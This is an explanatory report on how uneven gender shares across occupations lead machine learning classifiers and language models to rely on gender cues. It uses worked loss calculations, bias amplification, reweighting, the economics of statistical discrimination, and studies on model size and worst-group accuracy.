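# Occupation and gender correlations as a source of bias in machine learning models

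## How occupation and gender become linked in training data

Most occupations have more workers of one gender than the other. A machine learning model, a program that adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples, can learn this pattern when the examples mention people and their jobs. It can then use a person's gender to guess their job, or their job to guess their gender. Researchers study this as a source of bias because the guesses tend to be wrong for people who don't fit the pattern, such as female surgeons and male nurses. The models range from small programs that sort online biographies by occupation to the large language models behind chatbots and some tools for screening job applicants.

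### Female shares in the workforce and in text

The usual reference for the United States is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, a yearly table based on a household survey. It lists the percentage of workers in each occupation who are women. The latest figures, for 2025, average eleven months because the bureau collected no data in October during the federal government shutdown.

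A collection of text has its own percentage of women in each occupation. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) gathered nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. The right-hand column below shows the percentage of women in each, as reported in *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022).

| Occupation | Female share, US workers, 2025 | Female share, online biographies |
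|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| Nurses | 87.3% | 90.8% |
| Accountants | 59.1% | 36.7% |
| Professors | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| Lawyers | 42.9% | 38.3% |
| Surgeons | 25.9% | 14.8% |
| Software developers | 20.3% | 15.8% |
| Electricians | 3.5% | not covered |

The occupations fall in mostly the same order in each column, but the percentages differ. A quarter of American surgeons are women, compared with about a seventh of the surgeons in the biographies. Women are a majority of American accountants but a minority of those in the biographies. Some of the difference may come from mismatched categories (the bureau counts auditors with accountants) and some from who has a biography on the web, in which country and in which year. Whatever the reason, a model trained on the biographies learns only from the proportions in the right-hand column.

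Wikipedia's biographies are skewed much more heavily toward men. *Wikigender* (2022) counted 1,383,430 biographies in the English edition, of which 16.58% were about women. Men outnumbered women in every field except modelling.

Large language models train on bigger and messier collections of text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the open language model OLMo. They drew 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation's name. Female words were more frequent for only 28 occupations, and homemaker had the highest female share at 84.8%. This method is imprecise, since the "he" in a sentence about a nurse may refer to the patient. If web text mentions men more often in general, that also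 shifts every occupation's count towards male words.

Writers also tend to mention gender more often when discussing occupations with a larger share of women. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) found this pattern in large text collections while testing whether gender is mentioned more when it is unusual for the job, as in "female carpenter" or "male nurse", just as people remark on a blue banana more readily than on a yellow one. Mentions of gender rose with the occupation's female share, with a correlation of 0.49, and this held for mentions of men (0.42) as well as of women (0.50). Text about nursing therefore tends to contain more gender words than text about carpentry, which gives a model more material from which to learn the link.

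The shares of men and women in an occupation also change over time. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a research organisation, traced occupations over fifty years and found that the shares changed a lot in some as women entered the workforce and hardly at all in others. Old text reflects the shares at the time it was written, and a model may train on old and new text together.

### One biography as a training example

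De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate their task with the biography of an invented nurse, Nancy Lee. The first sentence gives her job, and the rest says that she graduated from Lehigh University with honours in 1998 and has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The researchers remove the first sentence, and a program has to infer from the remaining text that she is a nurse.

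That program is a classifier, which takes the remaining text as input and picks one answer from a fixed list of 28 occupations. The correct answer, "nurse", is the example's label. A feature is any property of the input that the classifier can use. In the simplest version the team trained, each feature is the presence or absence of a word, so "diabetes", "patient", "surgery" and "she" are all the same kind of feature. The input doesn't indicate that "patient" is about nursing while "she" is about Nancy Lee.

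A gender cue is anything in the input that signals a person's gender. Nancy Lee's biography contains two kinds, her first name and the pronoun "she". The word "husband" would be another. Researchers often delete names, pronouns and titles before training. A proxy is a feature that still carries gender information after that deletion. When De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a neural network to predict gender from biographies without the explicit cues, the words it weighted most heavily consistently included "women", "husband" and "mother".

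The link between "she" and "nurse" is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but is not what the task is about. A man with the same degree and experience as a female nurse would be just as much a nurse. The phrase "patient support" is relevant to the task, because supporting patients is part of a nurse's work. Many words fall between these two cases. Men and women in the same occupation may have different specialisms, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, in which case the name of a specialism is both evidence of the occupation and a proxy for gender.

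During training, the computer adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce a penalty called the loss. For each biography the classifier spreads its probability over the 28 occupations, and a standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct label. If "nurse" gets 90% for Nancy Lee, the penalty is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. Average loss is the mean over all n training examples:

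average loss = (1/n) × Σ −ln(probability of the correct label)

Ordinary training minimises that one number, sometimes with a small extra term that keeps the model simple. The formula doesn't account for why a feature helps, so if a gender cue lowers the average, training will tend to put weight on it. A gender cue can lower the average because of the uneven shares in the table above.

An average over all examples can hide differences between groups, so researchers also sort the examples by occupation and gender. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) lists the sizes of the 56 groups formed by 28 occupations and two genders in the training portion of the biographies. Male professors are the largest group, with 42,130 people, and female rappers the smallest, with 88. Women make up 46% of the roughly 257,000 biographies, so the dataset looks close to balanced until it is split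 by occupation. The 1,308 female surgeons are about 0.5% of the total, so they have little effect on an average that counts each biography equally.

### From gender to occupation, and from occupation to gender

Labelling Nancy Lee's biography means inferring her occupation from evidence that includes gender cues. A language model often has to infer gender from occupation instead. It predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, and its training also minimises an average loss, with the actual next word as the label. Orgad and Belinkov give the example of a sentence in which a programmer said that "he" or "she" would finish the work tomorrow, with the pronoun left blank. The occupation is the best available clue to the missing pronoun.

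Recent models still make this second inference. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted versions of the open model OLMo 3 to write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt didn't specify a gender, the model usually supplied one. The odds of a female character were 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

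Both inferences draw on the same counts. Here are the nurses and surgeons from the biography training data:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 11,189 | 1,127 |
| Surgeons | 1,308 | 7,521 |

In the table, 91% of the nurses are women, and 90% of the women are nurses, compared with 13% of the men. The odds of being a nurse are 57 times as high for a woman as for a man, and the odds of being a woman are 57 times as high for a nurse as for a surgeon. The two ratios are equal because both reduce to (11,189 × 7,521) ÷ (1,127 × 1,308). A dataset that supports inferring gender from occupation therefore also supports inferring occupation from gender.

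The guesses also depend on how common each job is. Across all 28 occupations, the training data contain three times as many female professors as female nurses, so "she" alone would make professor a likelier guess than nurse. The pronoun helps separate nurses from surgeons once other words have narrowed the possible occupations, as "surgery" and "patient" do for Nancy Lee. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that their classifier may use gender in this way to separate otherwise similar occupations with very different shares of women, such as physician and surgeon.

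Unlike Nancy Lee's biography, the sentence about the programmer has no right answer because it does not specify the programmer's gender. Testers therefore need an outside standard to judge the model's choices, and they often use labour statistics. Gadhia and colleagues use these statistics as a reference point but do not consider them a target for models to match.

### Correlation, use and harm

A correlation in the data, a model's use of that correlation, and harm to a person each require separate evidence, though discussions of bias often conflate them.

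Researchers can measure the correlation between occupation and gender by counting, and the count can accurately reflect the workforce. For example, 87.3% of American registered nurses are women. A model trained on data with this pattern might still make little use of it if the other words in a text are enough to identify the occupation. To show that a model uses the correlation, a researcher has to examine the model, for instance by changing "she" to "he" in a biography and checking whether the predicted occupation changes.

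A model can use gender without producing unequal results. A gender cue can push some women's biographies towards the right label and others away from it, and the two effects can cancel. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network placed some weight on the word "women" even for occupations in which it recognised men and women about equally well, although such weights are only a rough guide to what drives a prediction.

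Orgad and Belinkov make a related criticism of tests that measure only a model's internal representations. One of these, the Word Embedding Association Test, checks whether the representations place male names nearer to words like "career" and female names nearer to words like "family". Orgad and Belinkov argue that it is unclear how such an association would affect anyone, and earlier work they cite found no correlation between scores on this test and bias in practical tasks. A third of the papers they reviewed reported only internal measures. They contrast this with a hypothetical program that filters CVs. If it picked qualified men more often than qualified women, employers would overlook qualified women.

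The standard way to express such a difference is the true positive rate gap, or TPR gap. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members whom the classifier labels correctly. The TPR gap for an occupation is the women's rate minus the men's. For surgeons, the simplest classifier in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study gives:

TPR for women = 54.5%, TPR for men = 71%  
TPR gap = 54.5 − 71 = −16.5 percentage points

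A negative gap means that the classifier misses women more often than men. A gap on a test set becomes harmful only when someone relies on the labels, such as a recruiter searching for surgeons. For that occupation, the measure covers only people who really are surgeons, so it leaves out anyone the classifier wrongly labels as one. It is also unreliable for small groups. The training portion has 88 female rappers, so the test portion probably has about 34, and each of them changes the rate by roughly three percentage points.

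### Gender as two categories

Subtracting one gender's rate from the other's assumes that there are two genders, and most of the datasets record exactly two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports the percentage of women, which implies that the rest are men. De-Arteaga and colleagues took gender from the pronouns in each biography, and they acknowledge that the binary model "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". The Wikipedia data behind *Wikigender* had nine gender categories, including transgender and non-binary, but the study kept only the entries marked male or female, which excluded less than 1%. When Thaler and colleagues analysed text generated by language models, they discarded every passage that mixed male and female words or had neither.

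These choices leave out how models treat non-binary people and anyone who uses "they" or a newer pronoun. In the Wikipedia case, they also leave out people whose entry lists them as transgender. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022) adds a third category, which it detects through words such as "neutral", "nonbinary" and "they". However, a model's "they" for a surgeon can mean a non-binary surgeon or a surgeon of unstated gender, and this category combines the two. Orgad and Belinkov expect research on non-binary genders to require a new set of methods. Sample size is part of the difficulty, because less than 1% of the biographies, spread over a hundred occupations, would leave many occupations with too few people for a stable rate.

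## Why using gender lowers average error

A small invented dataset can show why training leads a model to use gender. It contains 1,000 surgeons, 15% of them women, and 1,000 nurses, 10% of them men. These shares are close to those in the online biographies.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Nurses | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,050 | 950 | 2,000 |

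The 150 female surgeons and 100 male nurses are counter-stereotypical cases, meaning examples that break the majority pattern.

### Gender as the only clue

A classifier with neither text nor gender can only guess, and it gets about half the labels right. With gender alone, it can label every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon, which is correct for 900 + 850 = 1,750 people, or 87.5%. It mislabels the other 250 people, who are all the male nurses and female surgeons, so its worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group where it does worst) is zero.

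Training minimises average loss, so the probabilities matter as well as the labels. Without gender, a classifier does best by giving each occupation 50%, for an average loss of 0.693 per person. With gender, the best probabilities are the shares in the table. Of the 1,050 women, 900 are nurses, so the best classifier gives a woman 0.857 for "nurse" and 0.143 for "surgeon". It gives a man 0.895 for "surgeon" and 0.105 for "nurse".

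| Group | People | Probability of correct label | Penalty per person | Total penalty | Total penalty without gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 900 | 0.857 | 0.154 | 138.7 | 623.8 |
| Male surgeons | 850 | 0.895 | 0.111 | 94.5 | 589.2 |
| Female surgeons | 150 | 0.143 | 1.946 | 291.9 | 104.0 |
| Male nurses | 100 | 0.105 | 2.251 | 225.1 | 69.3 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | | 0.375 | 750.3 | 1,386.3 |

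When the model uses gender, its error is almost three times as high for each female surgeon and more than three times as high for each male nurse. These two groups add 344 to the total error, but the error for the other 1,750 people falls by 980, so the average falls from 0.693 to 0.375.

The rare cases are an eighth of the examples and account for 69% of the loss that remains, but there are too few of them for their increase in loss to cancel the decrease on everyone else. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes ordinary training's poor results for minority groups to the greater effect that larger groups have on an average over all examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives a more general proof, which implies that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance as long as the test data resemble the training data.

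For these 2,000 people, knowing someone's gender reduces the average loss when predicting their occupation by 0.318, and knowing their occupation reduces the average loss when predicting their gender by the same amount. This reduction, called mutual information, is always symmetric. Using occupation to fill in "he" or "she" after "the nurse" can therefore reduce a language model's average loss as much as using gender to choose between nurse and surgeon can reduce a classifier's.

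### Where training settles

Training starts from an arbitrary probability and adjusts it in small steps, each of which slightly reduces the loss. With cross-entropy loss, each example pulls the model's score towards its own label with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model already gives that label. The pull is therefore close to zero for examples the model gets nearly right and close to one for those it gets badly wrong.

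For women, the model gives "nurse" some probability p. Each of the 900 female nurses raises p with strength 1 − p, and each of the 150 female surgeons lowers it with strength p.

| Probability of "nurse" for a woman | Upward pull of 900 nurses | Downward pull of 150 surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 450.0 | 75.0 |
| 0.750 | 225.0 | 112.5 |
| 0.857 | 128.6 | 128.6 |
| 0.950 | 45.0 | 142.5 |

The probability rises until the two pulls are equal:

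900 × (1 − p) = 150 × p, so p = 900 ÷ 1,050 = 0.857

At that point, each female surgeon has six times as much effect on the model's prediction as each female nurse, but there are six times as many nurses, so the effects cancel. Among the men, the effects of 850 surgeons, at 0.105 each, cancel those of 100 nurses, at 0.895 each.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change p. With ten times as many people in every group, both pulls would be ten times as strong and would still balance at p = 0.857.

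At this balance the probabilities are calibrated by gender. Among women to whom the model gives 0.857 for "nurse", 85.7% are nurses, and the probability it gives men also matches the share of them who are nurses. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that minimising average loss leads to such calibration in general. The closer a model's loss is to the lowest attainable, the smaller its calibration error for each group must be. They also trained a model to predict which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its scores were close to calibrated by gender and by race, and only slightly less so when they withheld the group variable.

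Calibration compares people who received the same score, so it allows large differences in score between people with the same occupation. In the example, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the average probability of "surgeon" is 0.895 for male surgeons and 0.143 for female surgeons.

### Adding the text

A real classifier also has the rest of the biography. The easiest way to combine the two kinds of evidence is with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "surgeon" divided by the probability of "nurse". Zero means that the two are equally likely, and positive numbers favour "surgeon". If the text and gender are independent sources of evidence, their log-odds add up:

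log-odds of "surgeon" = contribution of the text + contribution of gender

Being a man contributes ln(850 ÷ 100) = +2.14. Being a woman contributes ln(150 ÷ 900) = −1.79.

Now take a biography whose text mildly favours "surgeon", with log-odds of 1.0. On its own this text gives a probability of 0.73.

| | Text | Gender | Sum | Probability of "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1.0 | +2.14 | 3.14 | 0.96 |
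| Woman | 1.0 | −1.79 | −0.79 | 0.31 |

The same words lead to "surgeon" for a man and "nurse" for a woman. The model labels a woman a surgeon only if her text favours "surgeon" by odds of more than 6 to 1, and labels a man a nurse only if his text favours "nurse" by more than 8.5 to 1. The product of these two thresholds, 51, is the odds ratio of the table at the start of this section. In the real biographies, the odds ratio for nurses and surgeons was 57.

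Adding the log-odds requires that text and gender be independent given the occupation, so male and female surgeons would have to write the same kinds of biography, apart from the gender cue itself, and so would male and female nurses. Real biographies don't meet this condition. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained models to guess gender from biographies with explicit gender cues removed. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so knowing the occupation couldn't help and chance accuracy was 50%. A model based on which words were present reached 65.5%, and a neural network reached 68.2%.

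The text is therefore partly a gender cue. A model that added the text's contribution to the pronoun's would count some of the same evidence twice. Training corrects for much of this because it fits all the weights together, so the weight on "she" tends to be smaller if other words carry some of the same information. The figures in the example would change, but a cue would still lower the average loss if it added information about the occupation beyond what the model had learned from the text.

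### Choosing the likeliest label

So far the model has only reproduced the proportions in its data. Most uses of a classifier need a single answer, usually the label with the highest probability. With gender as the only clue, the model gives every woman a 0.857 probability of being a nurse, so it labels every woman a nurse. The share of women who are nurses rises from 86% in the data to 100% in the output, and the share of surgeons who are women falls from 15% to zero.

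A model's outputs can show a stronger link between gender and occupation than its training data do, which researchers call bias amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) measures it by comparing gender proportions in the training data with those in the model's outputs. In its example, women are 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% of the people the model labels as cooking.

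A classifier could preserve the proportions by drawing each label at random according to its probabilities. It would then label about 150 women as surgeons, which is the correct number, but only about 21 of them would actually be surgeons. Accuracy over all 2,000 people would fall from 87.5% to 78%. A developer who wants the highest accuracy will therefore choose the most likely label each time and accept the amplification.

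Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, prove that even the best possible classifier can predict the larger class more often than it occurs. Their proof assumes two classes of unequal size and features that are independent given the class. When the features separate the classes poorly, class size predicts the label better than the features do, so the classifier chooses the larger class nearly every time. In one case with weak features, the larger class has 75% of the examples but, by their formula, receives almost 99% of the predicted labels. Any change that removed this excess would make the classifier less accurate.

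Roughly the same pattern appears in real data. The larger class made up a similar share of a diabetes dataset (66%) and a breast cancer dataset (63%), but the diabetes features separated the classes less well. The classifier over-predicted the larger class by 8 percentage points in the diabetes data, compared with 2 in the breast cancer data. The calculation is the same as for the women in the example, where nurses are the larger class, although these datasets have nothing to do with gender.

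In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) varied the imbalance directly. They divided photographs of clothing into two classes and inverted the colours of some of them to represent gender. When inversion was equally common in both classes, the trained networks showed no amplification. Amplification grew with the imbalance until inversion almost determined the class. It disappeared when the imbalance was complete, because a perfect link can't become stronger. Since the researchers assigned the inversions at random within each class, nothing else about the images could explain the pattern.

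The effect is smaller in the online biographies because the text also provides evidence of occupation. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data and 11.6% of the surgeons their simplest classifier labelled correctly.

The same choice arises when a language model generates text. If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.90 after "the nurse" and always outputs the most likely word, it will write "she" every time. If it samples from its probabilities, it will write "he" for about one nurse in ten.

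### Counting the four groups equally

Using gender helps because the groups differ in size. One way to check this is to keep the same 2,000 people and change only how much each person counts. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard method, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data. This is a form of reweighting, which makes errors on some groups count for more in training. In the example, female surgeons are 7.5% of the data, so each gets a weight of 13.3, while each female nurse gets 2.2.

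Every group now has the same total weight. Among the women, the surgeons' and nurses' effects on p cancel out when p is 0.5, so training converges there. The same is true of the men. Gender no longer changes the probabilities, and the lowest possible loss is 0.693 with or without it.

With the old probabilities, the average penalty over the four groups would now be (0.154 + 0.111 + 1.946 + 2.251) ÷ 4 = 1.116, well above the 0.693 that a model gets by ignoring gender. The people and their genders are the same as before, so whether using gender lowers the average penalty depends on how the average weights the groups.

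Smaller changes in the weights have intermediate effects. The balance among women moves from 0.857 to 0.75 if errors on female surgeons count double, to 0.67 if they count triple, and to 0.5 if they count six times as much. Among men, gender stops mattering when errors on male nurses count 8.5 times as much. With both changes in place, a biography whose text favours "surgeon" by 1.0 gets the same probability of "surgeon", 0.73, for a man and a woman. Large neural networks can memorise the rare examples instead of relying less on gender, so reweighting has more mixed results in practice than this arithmetic suggests.

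### Statistical discrimination in economics

Economists described the same calculation decades before researchers trained classifiers on biographies. They usually distinguish statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses group membership to fill in missing information, from discrimination caused by an employer's dislike of a group. The lecture notes *Discrimination* (Williams, 2015) trace the statistical theory to papers by Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973.

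Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out Phelps's model in a simple form. An employer wants to know a worker's skill but has only a test score, which equals the skill plus random error. The best estimate is a weighted average:

estimated skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

The weight γ (gamma) is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. Suppose two applicants both score 70, one from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. If γ is 0.5, the employer's estimates are 65 and 60. If γ is 0.9, they are 69 and 68. With a perfect test, γ is 1, so both estimates are 70 and the group average has no effect.

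The test score corresponds to the text of a biography, and the group average corresponds to the gender cue. In the machine learning paper *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2019) add the same amount of random error to everyone's features and show that a predictor with access to group membership relies on it more as the error grows. This happens even with unlimited data and equally good features for both groups.

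Economists disagreed about whether an accurate inference of this kind is discrimination. Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius argued that treating each member of a group as having the group's average characteristics is discrimination even when the employer is right about the average. Lester Thurow likewise defined statistical discrimination as judging individuals by their group's average rather than by their own characteristics.

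Aigner and Cain reject this. They define discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity and apply the test to groups. An employer who pays everyone their expected productivity will overpay some people and underpay others, but the errors cancel within each group. They compare this to offering all college graduates one wage equal to their average productivity, which underpays the best graduates without discriminating against graduates as a group. They also question Thurow's distinction. A test score is in a sense a group characteristic too, since the employer relies on how people with that score perform on average.

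Theirs is a good objection to the idea that a model could judge people without generalising. The phrase "patient support" also points to nursing only because most people who use it are nurses. But two features of the classifier weaken their defence in the biography example.

The defence depends on errors cancelling within each group, and they stop cancelling when the model outputs only the most likely label. When it outputs probabilities, the 1,050 women's probabilities of being a surgeon add up to 150, which matches the number of female surgeons. When it outputs only labels, none of the women is labelled a surgeon. By Aigner and Cain's own test, which compares what a group receives with what its members are, the women then receive too little.

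The inference also has to be accurate for the people the model is applied to. Women make up a smaller share of surgeons in the online biographies than in the American workforce. A model trained on the biographies would therefore underestimate how many of the women in an American staff directory are surgeons, even before it assigned any labels. Aigner and Cain expected competition to drive out employers whose beliefs about group averages were wrong, but nothing corrects a trained classifier unless someone checks its results and retrains it.

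A person can still object to a prediction based on an accurate probability. Khani and Liang show a tradeoff between two kinds of error. In their linear model, leaving out group membership makes the predictions too low on average for the group with the higher true average. Including it removes that error, but then two people with identical ability get different predictions. When the features are noisy, both options produce error, and arithmetic can't determine which error matters more. *Statistical Discrimination*, a law review article by Starr (2023), opens with a case about race in which the stakes for individuals were high. In the settlement over concussions among American football players, some doctors submitted test scores they had adjusted for the player's race, and others reported pressure to do so.

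In this report, "bias" means unequal error rates between men and women in the same occupation. An accurate inference about a group can still produce this bias, because a qualified woman needs stronger evidence than an equally qualified man.

### When the text settles the label

Using gender noticeably lowers average error only when the rest of the text leaves some uncertainty about the occupation. Suppose a biography mentions twenty years of performing heart operations, and the text favours "surgeon" by log-odds of 10. The probability of "surgeon" is then above 0.999 for both men and women, so the gender cue can barely reduce the loss. If every biography were like this, training a model to minimise average loss would hardly favour using gender, however uneven the groups were.

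Biographies are often less clear than this. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, the median biography has 72 tokens and the shortest has 18. Their simplest classifier failed to recognise 29% of male surgeons, even though being male made a person more likely to be classified as a surgeon.

The table below uses Leino and colleagues' formula to show how the effect of gender declines as the text improves. It covers the 2,000 surgeons and nurses, with separate results for men and women. In each row, the classifier combines text and gender optimally and chooses the most likely label.

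| Accuracy with text alone | Accuracy with text and gender | Female surgeons labelled correctly | Male surgeons labelled correctly | TPR gap for surgeons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| 69% | 87.8% | 10% | 100% | −90 |
| 84% | 91.8% | 54% | 98% | −44 |
| 93% | 96.2% | 82% | 99% | −17 |
| 98% | 98.6% | 94% | 99% | −5 |

With text alone, men and women have the same chance of a correct label, shown in the left-hand column. In the middle row, adding gender raises overall accuracy by about 8 points but lowers accuracy for female surgeons from 84% to 54%. In the row below, overall accuracy rises by only 3 points but the gap is still 17 points, so a cue that barely improves the average can still substantially harm a small group.

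Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this relationship. They measure the gap between the average score for one gender in an occupation and the average for everyone in that occupation. For the best possible model, this gap is at least the product of two numbers: how much the occupation's share differs between men and women, and the fraction of the original uncertainty about the label that remains after the model has used all its evidence. With gender as the only clue, the two numbers in the example are 0.375 and 0.436, and their product is 0.164. If perfect prediction is possible, the remaining uncertainty is zero and so is the bound. In their experiments, the gap did not shrink as they added training examples. This fits the theory, because more examples of the same kind don't make any one person's data more informative.

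It is less obvious how to measure what gender adds to a given text. In *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) propose a quantity called unique information, the information about the label that is in the spurious feature and not in the relevant ones. They prove that adding relevant features can't increase it. In a set of bird photographs where most waterbirds appear against water, the background had far more unique information about the type of bird than the bird itself did. Reweighting the data drastically reduced the background's unique information.

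Their measure can be zero even when gender still lowers average error. It is zero whenever adding random noise to the evidence in the text could produce a substitute for the gender cue. The text in the table, at 93% accuracy, meets that condition, but adding gender still raises accuracy to 96.2% because gender is a second, independent clue. Gender fails to lower average error only under the stricter condition that men and women with the same text have the same chance of being surgeons.

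A trained model may still use gender even when the relevant features determine the label completely. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that the usual explanation for spurious correlations assumes the relevant features are only partly informative. They constructed tasks in which those features were fully informative, and ordinary training still put weight on the spurious one. The argument from average error can't explain this result, which they attribute to two causes. First, the geometry of the data can lead a linear classifier to rely on the spurious feature even if training never stops. Second, training picks up the correlation in its first steps and removes it so slowly that some of it remains whenever training stops.

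### What the argument predicts

The argument leads to three predictions about trained models. The figures below apply to a classifier that chooses the most likely label and is 84% accurate when it uses only the text.

1. **Gaps grow with imbalance.** Suppose surgeons and nurses are equally numerous and the majority gender has the same share in both. With a 60% majority, the TPR gap for surgeons is −10 points. It grows to −27 with a 75% majority and −52 with a 90% majority. In an occupation where men are the minority, the gap should have the opposite sign. A result of this kind would not be conclusive on its own, since a small group also gives a model fewer examples from which to learn how its members write.

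2. **Gaps shrink as the text becomes more informative.** Longer and more specific biographies should produce smaller gaps, and so should models that extract more from the same words. Occupations that are easy to confuse with one another should have larger gaps than distinctive ones with the same female share. If a model's gaps stayed the same when the text left almost no doubt about the occupation, they would need another explanation.

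3. **Gaps shrink when errors on counter-stereotypical cases cost more.** With the original 1,000 surgeons and 1,000 nurses, the gap is −44 points. It falls to −28 if errors on female surgeons and male nurses count double, and to −13 if they count four times as much. When all four groups have equal weight, it is zero. Overall accuracy should fall at the same time, because the model is giving up a cue that helps with most people.

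## What average error leaves out: learning order, memorisation and model size

The calculation in the previous section treats female surgeons with similar texts alike, but a large neural network can tell them apart. Nancy Lee's biography mentions Lehigh University and the year 1998, and a network with enough adjustable numbers can attach the label "nurse" to that combination of details. It can do the same for every biography in the training data, including those of the female surgeons. The penalty on each example then falls close to zero, so by the end of training the counter-stereotypical cases hardly change the weights.

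Such a network makes no mistakes on the female surgeons it trained on, but it can still mislabel new ones. The details that identified the old ones don't appear in a new surgeon's biography, so the prediction depends on whatever general pattern the network learned. If that pattern includes gender, the network is less likely to label her a surgeon.

### Memorising the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues studied this problem in overparameterised models, which have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit every training example. They explain it with a simplified linear model in which each example has three kinds of feature:

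- The core feature is noisy evidence about the label itself, like a description of someone's work.
- The spurious feature agrees with the label for the majority and disagrees for the minority, like a gender cue.
- The noise features are random numbers that together identify a single example, like Lehigh University and 1998.

The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With enough noise features, many sets of weights fit every training example. Ordinary training approaches the smallest-norm solution, the set with the lowest sum of squared weights relative to the margin by which it separates the classes.

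To memorise an example, the model puts weight on that example's own noise features. This barely affects any other prediction, but it adds to the sum of squares. A model that uses the spurious feature fits the whole majority with one modest weight and has to memorise only the minority. A model that uses the core feature has to memorise everyone for whom the core feature is misleading, which is a fixed fraction of the whole dataset. Sagawa and colleagues prove bounds of this form, where a, b and c are positive constants:

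sum of squares using the spurious feature ≤ a + b × (number of minority examples)  
sum of squares using the core feature ≥ c × (number of all examples)

The spurious feature gives the lower sum when the minority is small enough. In the surgeon and nurse example, a model that relies on gender has to memorise roughly 250 of the 2,000 people, while one that relies on text that is 84% accurate has to memorise 320. If the text were 93% accurate, the model would have to memorise only 140, and the text would give the lower sum.

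If this linear model can fit every example, reweighting the examples doesn't change the outcome, because training approaches the same smallest-norm solution however much each error counts.

Sagawa and colleagues tested larger models on two sets of photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, models label hair as blond or not, and blond men are the smallest group. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new photographs.

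| Training | Model size | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any | Below 50% | About 56% |
| Reweighted | Small | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Reweighted | Large enough to fit every example | Falls below 40% | 57.6% at best |

Larger models were more accurate on average, and with ordinary training the best ones exceeded 95% on both datasets. The large reweighted models made no training errors, but the small ones still made errors on training examples from the worst group (12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds), so those examples were still influencing the small models' weights.

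A more direct check used simulated data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority. The best small model reached 71.5% accuracy on the worst group, while the largest models levelled off at about 45%. Large models did best on the worst group when the researchers either replaced the spurious feature with pure noise or made the groups equal in size. Larger models therefore did worse on that group only when the spurious feature was informative and the groups were unequal in size.

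The formal proof requires the majority to make up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, a more extreme imbalance than any in the biographies. It also assumes that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core one, which Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge need not be true.

### Whether larger models do worse

A year later, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reported a seemingly opposite result in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better.

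The two studies trained their models differently. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell with model size under reweighting, where small models did fairly well and larger ones could therefore do noticeably worse. Pham and colleagues minimised plain average loss, because they were interested in cases where nobody has recorded which group each example belongs to. When Sagawa and colleagues trained that way, they too found no decline with size, since worst-group accuracy was poor throughout. In both studies, then, making a model larger did not worsen the results of ordinary training.

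Studies differ on whether larger models help. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, size helped only networks pre-trained on other data. On Waterbirds, a pre-trained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Pre-trained models also improved steadily with size on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, but not on CelebA. Networks that started from random weights did not get better or worse with size.

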